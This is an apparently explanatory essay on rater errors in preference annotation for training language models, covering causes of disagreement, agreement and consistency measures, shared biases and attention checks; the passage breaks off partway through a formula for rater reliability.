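# Rater errors in preference annotation: their sources, and which of them raters share

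## What raters do and what counts as an error

In preference annotation, people called raters record which of two or more answers from a language model is best, or give each answer a score. AI developers use these labels to train their models. Some raters are specialists, and others are crowdworkers, whom developers hire through online platforms without asking what they know about the subject. All raters make mistakes, so developers train their models on some mistaken labels. The harm a mistake does depends largely on whether other raters make the same one.

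Language models now do part of this work. Lambert (2025) reports in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which he was still revising in September 2026, that labels from models perform about as well as human ones in academic experiments. He adds that the leading laboratories nevertheless still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that no open model has yet been released with both its full human preference data and the methods behind it. Outsiders who study rater error therefore work mostly from a few public datasets and borrow from research on other kinds of labelling.

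### One comparison, from prompt to training

Suppose a user asks a chatbot: "I'm camping at 3,000 metres. Will pasta take longer to cook up there?" The model produces two answers. Answer A says in two sentences that it will, because water boils at about 90 °C at that height, and suggests allowing a few extra minutes. Answer B fills the screen. It explains air pressure under its own heading, recommends thin pasta and a lid, lists what to pack for the stove, and states flatly that a spoonful of salt will bring the boiling point back to 100 °C. The claim about salt is false, since a spoonful raises the boiling point by well under one degree. Everything else in both answers is true.

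A rater reads the prompt, two answers and written instructions, which on a commercial project can be intricate, with many priorities and corner cases, and then records a choice. In Anthropic's early work, raters used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and the even number of points ruled out a tie. Raters for HelpSteer2, a public dataset from Nvidia, scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two scores serves as the preference. Developers often discard this detail. Lambert notes that Anthropic and others reduced the scale to a binary label before training, with one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". "Chosen" means only that the answer was the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

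Developers then use the label to train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answer raters would prefer. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how the company used a screening test to pick about 40 contractors, who ranked model outputs on some 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This last step gives the method its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own raters and researchers, rather than to human values in some broader sense. Developers have since added further stages. Some skip the separate reward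 model and adjust the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how choices relate to quality. Each answer has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1 and the reward model gives a label for A a probability of 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, and equal scores would give 0.5. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the sum of −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all labelled pairs. With scores of 2.0 and 1.0, a label for A adds 0.31 to that sum and a label for B adds 1.31. Each label also pushes on the gap between the scores,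 with a strength of one minus the probability the model gave that label. A label for A therefore widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, and a label for B narrows it with a strength of 0.73, almost three times as much. If 73 of 100 raters choose A and 27 choose B, the pushes balance and the gap stays at 1.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that the formula can be read as describing a noisy rater, who perceives each answer's score with some random noise and picks whichever looks higher at that moment. On this reading, all 27 raters who chose B did so because of noise around a single true score. That may be true of some of them, but there are other reasons to choose B.

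### Four causes of disagreement

A rater may slip. She reads both answers and prefers A, but clicks B because the better answer has been on that side for the last ten pairs. If she saw the pair again, she would choose A.

Two other raters both notice the false claim about salt but ignore it because salty pasta harms nobody. One wants the two-sentence reply. The other likes to know why water behaves as it does and also likes the packing list. They differ in taste, and neither has made a mistake. If the question had been about politics or disciplining children, they might have differed in values in the same way.

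Now suppose that the instructions say only "choose the more helpful answer". One rater takes this to mean the answer that deals with the question and picks A. Another takes it to mean the answer that does most to get the camper fed and picks B. The two may have identical tastes, and a sentence in the instructions about unrequested advice would lead them to the same choice. This sort of confusion is easy to produce. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

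Finally, suppose five raters who know nothing about boiling points compare the pair. Four choose B because it is longer and sounds confident. The fifth looks up the claim about salt and chooses A. In the dataset, the fifth rater looks like the unreliable one, and only someone who checks the claim will find that the other four were wrong. If the fifth rater hadn't checked it, all five would have chosen B, and their labels would have shown no sign of an error.

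All four cases can produce the same pattern in the data, with some labels for A and some for B, but they need different remedies. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, class slips and unclear guidelines as noise, which developers can reduce with better procedures, and differences of belief and experience as signal, which developers should keep. A bias that most raters share doesn't fit well in either category, because it is too regular to be noise and developers don't want to train on it as signal.

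It is harder to say how often each cause occurs in real preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, in which several raters judged each pair. After excluding pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference, they found that raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They then sorted samples of these disagreements by apparent cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was the most common, at 38% in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. An underspecified prompt contributed to about a fifth of the pairs in each sample, and errors in the answers, such as invented facts, contributed to 14% and 24%. They concluded that most disagreement comes from raters' individual leanings,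 not their mistakes.

The first half of that conclusion seems better supported than the second. The ten categories that Zhang and colleagues used describe the prompt and the answers. None of them covers a rater who misclicked or did not read, and such slips can't be detected from the text of a pair. A large difference in length between two answers gives raters a reason to disagree, but it doesn't show that they disagreed for that reason. The answers also came from models from 2024 or earlier, and raters may disagree about newer models' answers for other reasons.

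Later studies of harder material emphasize unreliable labels more. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped on 18.6% of the prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. They report that the inconsistency was systematic and leaned in one direction. However, their raters were judging harm rather than choosing between two answers to an everyday request. The researchers accept that raters probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

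### Three standards of error

Calling a label an error implies that another label, the reference label, was right. The reference label can come from the rater's own considered judgement, the written instructions, or the facts, and the choice can change whether a label counts as an error. The rater who knew about the salt and still wanted the packing list gave the correct label by her own judgement, but the same label was an error if the instructions told her to prefer brief answers.

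A rater's considered judgement is the choice they would make with enough time and attention, and would stand by on another day. Ghafouri and colleagues list the signs of such a judgement: it stays the same over time and under equivalent wordings, it predicts what the person actually chooses, and it fits with the person's related attitudes. This standard is good at catching slips, but it misses a rater who misreads "helpful" in the same way every time, because that rater is consistent. Sometimes a rater has no considered judgement to measure a label against. For example, a rater comparing two nearly identical greetings has no basis for a preference but still has to choose one, so the label doesn't record a preference and shouldn't be counted as an error.

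Written instructions are easier to apply, but raters can follow them faithfully and still produce a useless result. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a research team at the University of California, Los Angeles, that wanted its raters to agree on how violent various television programmes were. The raters reached high agreement, but their classification put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept. The fault lay in the instructions, which the raters had followed with hardly any errors.

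The facts are the firmest standard, but a rater's overall preference is a poor guide to them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports a regression of overall preference scores on ten types of error in model answers. Refusals to answer weighed most, while factual errors and inconsistencies weighed much less, so a rater could easily and sincerely prefer an answer with the facts wrong. Asking raters separately about accuracy may not solve the problem, because the researchers suspected that raters' first impression of the whole answer influenced their judgement of each type of error. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters' verdicts on correctness matched their verdicts on overall quality almost perfectly. This might mean that raters care a great deal about correctness, but it might equally mean that an answer they like seems correct to them. The reference label for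 a factual question therefore has to come from a known answer, a test or careful expert review rather than from the rater.

The standard to use depends on what the comparison is about. Kraus and Kroll arrange labelling tasks on a scale. One end covers observable matters, such as how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document, which have one true label, so any other label is a mistake. The middle covers things that guidelines can define but that still leave room for reasonable disagreement, such as what an image shows. The far end covers judgements that draw on a person's background and beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist, and that have no single correct label.

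In preference annotation, this suggests that the standard for error depends on the kind of comparison. For factual comparisons, the standard is the facts, regardless of how raters feel about them. For stylistic comparisons, it is the developer's instructions. If a developer asks for short answers, a rater who rewards padding has made an error. Where the instructions don't cover a stylistic choice, a rater can be wrong only about their own taste. For value-laden comparisons, the standard is the rater's considered judgement, and the auditor can check only whether the rater holds to it. If the developer instead imposes a policy, such as that the model should refuse certain requests, the instructions are again the standard, but the labels then measure how well raters apply the policy and give little information about what they value.

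Many pairs mix these kinds. In the pasta example, B contains a false claim, but that alone does not establish that A is better overall, because B also contains good advice that A lacks. Someone has to decide how much a false claim about salt should count against a useful packing list. If the instructions do not, an auditor who marks every label for B as an error is substituting his own weighting for the rater's. Similarly, a rater who sincerely enjoys long answers makes no error by her own standard, and makes one by the factual standard only when length leads her to prefer a falsehood.

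### Individual error and shared bias

Departures from the reference label fall into two groups. An individual error is a mistake that is independent from rater to rater. A shared bias is a departure in the same direction across most raters. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of disagreement in language labelling generally, draws a similar but not identical distinction between random and systematic variation. For example, a rater who always clicks on the left-hand answer is systematic, but his mistakes are still individual errors as long as the other raters do not share his habit.

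Averaging over several raters tends to cancel their individual errors, but it doesn't remove a bias they share, however many raters the developer hires. The reward model then learns the bias as if it were quality, and the language model learns to produce more of whatever the bias favors.

Some of the four causes can produce either individual or shared errors. A slip is normally an individual error. A difference of taste is an error only if the instructions specified what to prefer. An unclear instruction makes the labels inconsistent if raters read it in different ways, and creates a shared bias if most of them read it in the same unintended way. Ignorance of the subject can also cause either kind of error, as the raters who trusted the advice about salt illustrate.

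To check a preference dataset, an auditor first chooses a standard for each kind of comparison and measures how often the labels fail to meet it, using repeated items, agreement between raters, and reference labels. The auditor then looks for errors caused by inattention, fatigue, time limits and missing expertise. Next, the auditor tests for suspected biases, first towards longer answers and then towards confident tone, flattery and formatting. The auditor has to find out whether a few raters or most of them show each error or bias before saying which errors will survive averaging and how they will affect the trained model.

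## How to measure rater error

The simplest check on a preference dataset is to measure agreement, by giving two raters the same pair of answers and seeing whether they choose the same one. An auditor can also measure accuracy, by comparing raters' choices with reference labels, and test–retest consistency, by showing raters pairs they have already judged and seeing whether they choose the same answer again. A dataset can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

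### Agreement between raters

The most often quoted agreement figures are now historical, because they come from raters who compared answers from models of 2022 and 2023. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the raters who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and that a second group, whose labels OpenAI did not use for training, agreed on 77.3%. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which introduced the HH-RLHF dataset. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that human raters agreed 81% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots.

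The MT-Bench figure leaves out ties. When Zheng and colleagues counted them, agreement on the first turn of each conversation fell to 63%. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports a similar gap. Two raters judged each of 720 pairs from HH-RLHF and could choose "no preference". The two made the same choice on 59% of the pairs, or 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with any choice. Agreement rates from different datasets are therefore hard to compare unless their creators treated ties the same way.

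Some researchers report the reliability of pooled labels instead, which produces much higher numbers. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), a dataset of preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers, the researchers repeatedly divided the labels into random halves and estimated the preferences separately in each half. The split-half reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements carried a label and 0.966 when they did not. Because each half averages over many judgements, reliability can be this high even if individual raters often disagree. A bias that most raters share would appear in both halves, so this measure would not reveal it.

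Raw agreement also includes some luck. Two raters who choose at random between two answers will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, is

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If raters choose A and B equally often, P_e is 0.5, and 63% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.26. For tasks in which many raters each label a few items, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which applies the same idea and tolerates missing labels.

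*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates. Suppose two raters compare a new model with an old one, and each prefers the new model 90% of the time. They would agree on 82% of pairs by chance. If they agree on 90%, kappa is 0.44, but it would be 0.80 if they had used both labels equally often. An auditor should therefore report raw agreement and the frequency of each label alongside kappa. James also advises against fixed thresholds for "good" agreement, since the same score can mean different things on different tasks.

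### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared bias

Suppose two raters judge the same 1,000 pairs, and in each pair one of the two answers is correct. Each rater is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right on 640 pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 40 (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree on 680 pairs, or 68%.

Now suppose that 200 of the pairs resemble the pasta question, in which the answer with the false claim looks better. On these pairs, each rater is wrong 80% of the time. They are both wrong on 128 of them and both right on 8, which makes 136 agreements. On the other 800 pairs they are right 80% of the time, as before, and they agree on 544. The total is again 680, or 68%. But each rater now gives the right label on only 680 pairs (640 of the ordinary ones and 40 of the misleading ones), so accuracy has fallen from 80% to 68%. (Accuracy and agreement are both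 68% here only by coincidence.)

An auditor who looks only at agreement can't tell these datasets apart. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because kappa is 0.36 in both. Looking only at pairs on which the raters agree doesn't help either. The agreed label is wrong on 6% of those pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. Even a hundred raters per pair would not help, since every pair in both datasets would split about 80 to 20, and a majority vote would pick the wrong label on the misleading pairs.

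An agreement rate alone doesn't determine how accurate raters are. If two raters are equally accurate and their errors are independent, an agreement rate of A implies an accuracy of (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. For the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, this gives about 75%. But if the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were right on only 63% of the pairs. If the two groups shared a bias, both could have been less accurate than the formula implies. The formula can also underestimate accuracy, because it counts every difference of taste as a mistake.

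Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Most of the interviewees calculated agreement. They knew it did not establish correctness, but felt outsiders would not accept their labels without it. Harvey and colleagues also point out that managers who treat low agreement as rater error may reject the work of many raters, and refuse to pay them, when the instructions or the items are at fault.

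### Comparison with reference labels

Reference labels do distinguish the two datasets in the example. An auditor who draws 200 random pairs from each and determines the right answers will find that a rater was correct on about 80% of pairs in the first dataset and 68% in the second, plus or minus about six percentage points. With 100 pairs from each, the margin grows to eight or nine points, and the datasets become hard to tell apart.

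The random draw is important because people who prepare reference labels may prefer clear cases, which are quick to settle. If the auditor's 200 pairs included none of the misleading ones, raters in both datasets would score 80%. Two of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed had met this problem and said that unrepresentative reference labels would systematically miss errors.

The reference labels can also be wrong. A reference labeller who chooses between the two pasta answers without checking the claim about salt is just another rater, and comparing her labels with the others' measures only agreement. Anthropic's comparison of researchers with crowdworkers may also have measured only agreement. The researchers presumably knew more about what the company wanted, but nobody had established that their labels were correct.

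For differences of taste or values, which have no single correct label, Harvey and colleagues note that agreement isn't necessarily meaningful either.

### Asking the same rater twice

Test–retest consistency shows how far a rater's labels record a settled preference rather than a passing impression. Few researchers measure it. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, only 56 of which reported it. An experienced annotation manager they interviewed asked, "Like, check over your own work?" and seemed unfamiliar with the practice.

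*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly tested whether raters repeat their preference labels. Participants chose between two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries. The model had received personal information about the participant for only one of the answers. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer on 51 of 75 pairs (68%). They repeated their choice on 34 of the 46 pairs (74%) where they had first called an answer "much better", and on 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better".

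The sample is too small to establish that strong preferences are more stable. With 46 and 29 pairs, a gap this large would appear about one time in six even with no real difference, and pairs judged by the same person are not fully independent. The researchers nonetheless tested their reward model only on the "much better" labels. The overall figure of 68% is also imprecise, and it should not be applied to all preference data because the researchers picked pairs in which personal information changed the answer substantially, and people may be unsure how much personalization they want. Participants could also answer "about the same" on the second occasion, so in some of the 24 mismatches they may have lost their preference rather than reversed it.

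The formula from the worked example applies here too. If a rater has a settled preference on every pair but departs from it at random 20% of the time, two of their judgements of the same pair will match 68% of the time. If we assume the rater has settled preferences, a consistency of 68% therefore suggests that roughly one label in five differs from them.

Consistency is most useful alongside agreement. If raters repeat their own choices on 90% of pairs but agree with one another on only 65%, slips can't account for most of the disagreement. The raters probably differ in taste or read the instructions differently. If both figures are about 68%, slips alone could explain the disagreement. The raters might still share a bias, though, because a rater who always believes confident falsehoods will make that error consistently.

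Test–retest figures can mislead in other ways. A rater who remembers the earlier choice may repeat it to seem reliable. One who always clicks on the left-hand answer will also look consistent, unless the auditor swaps the answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) dealt with both problems by waiting a substantial time before the retest and reversing the order. Its raters scored how similar two texts were, not which was better, but the same design works for preferences. The study also included pairs of identical texts, and all 16 judgements of these in the first round were correct. On the ordinary pairs, however, the correlation between raters' scores for similarity of meaning was only 0.45, so raters can pass an easy test of attention and still differ on harder items.

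Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. They estimate that repeats would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. They also suggest 15 to 20 repeats are enough to judge an individual rater, which seems too few. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true consistency is 70% could score anywhere from 50% to 90%, and a rater who clicks at random would average 50%. A hundred repeats would narrow the range to about nine points either side of 70%.

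### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

For their main analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues searched for repeats in two existing datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms*. PRISM, released in 2024, contains people's scores for chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 crowdworkers to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a request for help with child trafficking as an example of 100. Neither set of scores comes from a direct choice between two answers.

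Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more, which is about one standard deviation of the differences within a rater. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median rate across raters was 36.7% in PluriHarms, close to the overall rate, but 56.4% in PRISM, almost three times the overall rate.

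The median and the overall rate for PRISM probably differ because they describe different sets of pairs, although a median can also exceed an overall rate if a few consistent raters supply most of the pairs. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues count 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM at the same similarity threshold, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The median of 56.4% fits this larger set much better. The paper does not reconcile the two counts.

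The larger set may not measure inconsistency. PRISM's raters often scored several models' answers to the same prompt. When Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the larger set to a similarity of 1.00, they still counted 14,576 inconsistent pairs, but only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the smaller set had both identical prompts and identical answers. Most of the larger set therefore probably consists of different answers to the same prompt, and a rater who scores a good answer higher than a bad one is not being inconsistent. The evidence is weak for the claim that the typical PRISM rater contradicted themselves on more than half of similar items.

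A related problem is that the PluriHarms count of 240 includes some sensible distinctions between prompts. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of these pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. For example, a request for pupils' personal details is more intrusive than a question about how a school records grades. On those four pairs, raters moved their scores by more than 15 points in the expected direction in about 106 of the 392 observations. The three pairs that differed only in wording give a fairer estimate. On those, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of observations, and by more than 30 in 17%.

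The clearest cases in PRISM are 44 pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. The scores within a pair differed by 35 points on average. One rater saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored the answer 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that only repeated the user's words, so on one occasion they had probably not read it. Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that in 25 cases the rater had no real preference, and that in 14 the rater had formed a preference on the spot from whatever stood out. All 25 concerned pleasantries or factual questions, partly because the researchers considered the kind of content when they classified each case.

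These cases show that raters sometimes contradict themselves badly, but not how often they do. Ghafouri and colleagues selected all 44 because the scores differed by at least 15 points, and they acknowledge that they can't estimate a base rate from such a sample.

The pairs of reworded prompts better distinguish individual error from shared bias. One pair asked for help with overriding the safety systems of a nuclear reactor. The first version used the phrase "ignoring alarms" and the second used "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". One rater scored them 100 and 0. The average also fell, from 79.6 to 64.7, so the new wording tended to move raters in the same direction. Another pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app. One version mentioned a security researcher, and the other came from someone studying the subject. About as many raters changed their scores by more than 30 points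 (22%, against 24% for the reactor), but the changes cancelled out, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3. Adding more raters would remove most of the error from individual changes like these, but it would not remove the shared shift in the reactor scores.

But the two reactor prompts may not be quite equivalent. The second mentions a goal of maximizing power output, which may have made it seem less sinister to some raters. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and with only seven pairs, one doubtful decision could affect the result.

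Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether a developer could identify inconsistent raters in advance from their age, sex, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and several psychological measures. They found almost no relationship, although the PluriHarms model covered only 97 raters and could have missed small effects. Li and colleagues had found that such traits predict how harmful people rate the prompts, but the traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation. These results suggest that hiring raters by background would slightly change their ratings but do little to make them more consistent.

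### Does inconsistency push ratings in one direction?

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and that a rater's inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with their average score. They conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive, so including them makes content look safer than it should.

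Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency across different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, rather than across repeated or reworded prompts. They divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that scores within a theme varied about as much as scores for unrelated prompts. But PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and severe prompts, so a rater's scores may vary within a theme because the rater notices the difference in severity.

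Careless answering could also produce the reported pattern. A rater who clicks at random on a scale from 0 to 100 will average about 50. Suppose careful raters give a group of harmful prompts an average of 70. A rater who reads half of these prompts and clicks at random on the rest will average about 60, and will look more permissive without having more permissive views. The same rater's scores will also vary more within a theme. Random clicking pulls averages toward the middle of the scale, so it also raises low ones.

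Random clicking may explain part of the gap but not all of it. Raters who never read a prompt would average 50, so they could fall 13 points behind the consistent raters only if the consistent raters averaged above 63. The scale can also create the correlation by limiting how much a rater's scores vary. A strict rater who scores nearly every prompt on a theme between 90 and 100 has much less room to vary than a permissive rater who uses the middle of the scale. The variance can reach 2,500 at an average of 50, but only 900 at an average of 90. Dividing by each rater's own variation reduces this problem but may not remove it.

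Ghafouri and colleagues do not rule out these explanations. They argue against inattention by noting that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content. This is some evidence that carelessness is not the sole cause, but it does not address the direction of the gap. A better test would use the harmless prompts, such as a question about the degrees Goldman Sachs executives hold, which raters scored 6.2 on average. If inconsistent raters are permissive, they should score such prompts at 6 or below, and if they are careless, they should score them higher than other raters do. Li and colleagues have released the ratings, so anyone could run this test.

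Removing the less consistent raters also seems to change fewer majority labels than the reported 18.6% of prompts. In their simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each of 150 prompts and took a majority vote on whether the harm score exceeded 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 labels (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The reported figure probably adds the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

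Even that number is hard to interpret, because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, on which a few votes can change the result. Removing any half of the raters would flip some labels, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many would flip if they removed half at random. They also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. For now, their results are a good reason to include repeated items in a dataset, but not to discard raters whose scores vary.

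### Items, raters and the task itself

When raters disagree, a developer wants to know whether to replace the items, the raters or the task. Dsouza and Kovatchev tried to separate these causes. They had 33 computer science graduate students judge the quality of answers under deliberately general instructions. Each student used two formats at different times, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 in one and choosing between the two answers to a prompt in the other. The researchers converted the scores into preferences to compare the formats.

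Students agreed with each other about as often when scoring answers (54%, kappa 0.38) as when choosing between them directly (59%, kappa 0.40). This counts against the common belief that people find it easier to compare answers than to score them. Students matched their own choices across the two formats only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students matched within one format.

The pairs that raters disagreed on also changed with the format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a pair ambiguous if two raters were at least three points apart on a five-point range. About 10% of pairs were ambiguous in the scoring format and 13% in the choice format, but the overlap between the two groups was only 0.25 (1 would mean identical groups), compared with about 0.11 expected by chance. The researchers conclude that few pairs are ambiguous in themselves, and that disagreement depends mostly on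 the format and on who does the rating. Their evidence that the rater matters comes from comparing the students with language models, which agreed with one another more than the students did. They did not compare the students with other groups of people.

Dsouza and Kovatchev's design can't show that the format caused the changes. The students did the two tasks on different occasions, and no student repeated a task in the same format. Some would have changed their minds even if the format had stayed the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants changed their minds on about a third of pairs after three days, with no change of format. Slips would also reduce the overlap between ambiguous items, because a student who misclicks on a pair once is unlikely to misclick on it again. The finding that few items are always ambiguous is probably sound, but random error may explain much of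 what Dsouza and Kovatchev attribute to the format.

A study of hate speech labelling gives stronger evidence that the task can shift the labels of a whole group of raters. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 crowdworkers to five screen layouts, with the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions in each. Raters who answered both questions about a tweet on one screen marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech and 51.6% as offensive. Those who went through all their tweets for hate speech, and then again for offensive language, marked 33.5% as hate speech. Those who did the two rounds in the opposite order marked 59.0% as offensive.

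Kern and colleagues assigned the layouts at random, so they can attribute these differences to the layout rather than the raters. A developer who used only one of the layouts could not have noticed its effect, however well the raters agreed. The raters in this study judged single tweets, and comparisons between two answers may be less sensitive to layout. A developer can test this by randomly assigning raters to two versions of the instructions or the screen and comparing how often each group prefers, say, the longer answer. If the groups differ, the developer still needs reference labels, or a clearer decision about what raters should reward, to choose between the versions.

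## Inattention and low effort

Some raters label answers they have only skimmed or not read at all. If a rater clicks at random, half of the labels will be right by luck, and the other half will be individual errors, which averaging tends to cancel. But a rater in a hurry may instead pick whichever answer is longer, or ask a chatbot to choose. If many raters take the same shortcut, their errors will be correlated.

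Developers check raters' labels, response times, and written explanations for signs of low effort. Each check misses some careless raters and wrongly flags some careful ones.

### Attention checks

An attention check is an item with an obvious answer that the developer inserts to catch raters who aren't reading. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced a preference dataset called Community Alignment, gives the example of a request for a school science essay, where the answers were an essay, a joke, a recipe and some text about booking a cruise. Such checks made up 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase, and the researchers removed anyone who failed two or more. Each rater completed ten training tasks, so the average rater saw only about one check, and the rule can't have caught many people by itself. Over the whole project, the researchers removed more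 than 350 raters for failing several quality checks of any kind, and 3,603 raters took part.

Removing every rater who fails an attention check removes some careful raters too. Suppose a developer hires 1,000 raters, of whom 50 click at random and 950 are careful. Each rater gets four checks with two possible answers, and careful raters fail 3% of checks. If the developer removes everyone who fails a check, about 47 random clickers and 109 careful raters will go. If the developer allows one failure, only about 5 careful raters will go, but about 16 random clickers will stay.

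Raters who read only some of the pairs are harder to catch. A rater who clicks at random on one pair in five will pass all four checks about two times in three, but will get a tenth of even the easiest pairs wrong.

Passing the checks also doesn't mean that a rater will do the real task well. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in German TikTok comments, gave candidates a qualification test. It excluded one candidate who passed two of the three checks, because the threshold was 80%, so a single slip was enough to fail. It also excluded a candidate who passed the checks but disagreed too often with the others about whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively (an average kappa of 0.13). This second candidate may have been careless on the harder items, or may have had a different idea of what counts as negative.

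### Speed, repeated choices and thin justifications

A very short response time is good evidence of carelessness when nobody could have read the text that fast. If two answers are 300 words each, a rater who chooses between them in five seconds hasn't read both. Less extreme times are ambiguous. An expert may spot a fatal mistake in the first line, and a rater who has already seen the prompt several times doesn't need to reread it. Some raters have to work fast. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a contractor whose client sharply cut the time allotted to each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Slow work doesn't prove care either. In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025), people's slower answers were less likely to be correct, presumably because people took longer on hard items.

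An auditor can catch a rater who always clicks on the same side, but only if the developer has randomized the placement of the answers. If a new model's answer always appears on the left, a careful rater who prefers the new model will choose the left nearly every time. With random placement, a careful rater will choose each side about half the time, give or take ten percentage points over 100 pairs. A milder lean towards one side may be common to most people. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a classic psychology experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned position as a reason. Random placement deals with this lean even if all raters share it, because each answer benefits from it equally often.

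Long runs of identical labels may come from a rater who has stopped paying attention, but they also occur by chance. If the answers in each pair are randomly assigned to sides, a careful rater who judges 200 pairs has about an even chance of choosing the same side eight times in a row at some point. A run of "about the same" labels may only mean that the developer loaded a batch of nearly identical answers. Checking for runs also misses raters who click at random, because they produce no more runs than careful raters do.

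Empty or vague justifications can reveal raters who have nothing to say about the answers. Community Alignment asked for a written reason with 28% of the labels in the main phase, and removed raters who repeatedly gave poor ones. It required everyone to write in English so that managers could audit the results, even raters judging answers in Hindi, French, Italian or Portuguese. The recruiting company had screened for some English, but a careful rater who finds it hard to write in English may still give a short, vague reason.

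Other methods use all of a person's answers together. Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis (2026), in *Learning to Pay Attention*, train models to learn which survey answers usually go together, then look for respondents whose answers don't fit. This works best when a survey asks about the same thing in several ways, which preference tasks rarely do. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, propose a method for preference labels. They add a reliability parameter β for each rater s to the Bradley–Terry model:

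P(rater s prefers A to B) = σ(β_s (r_A − r_B))

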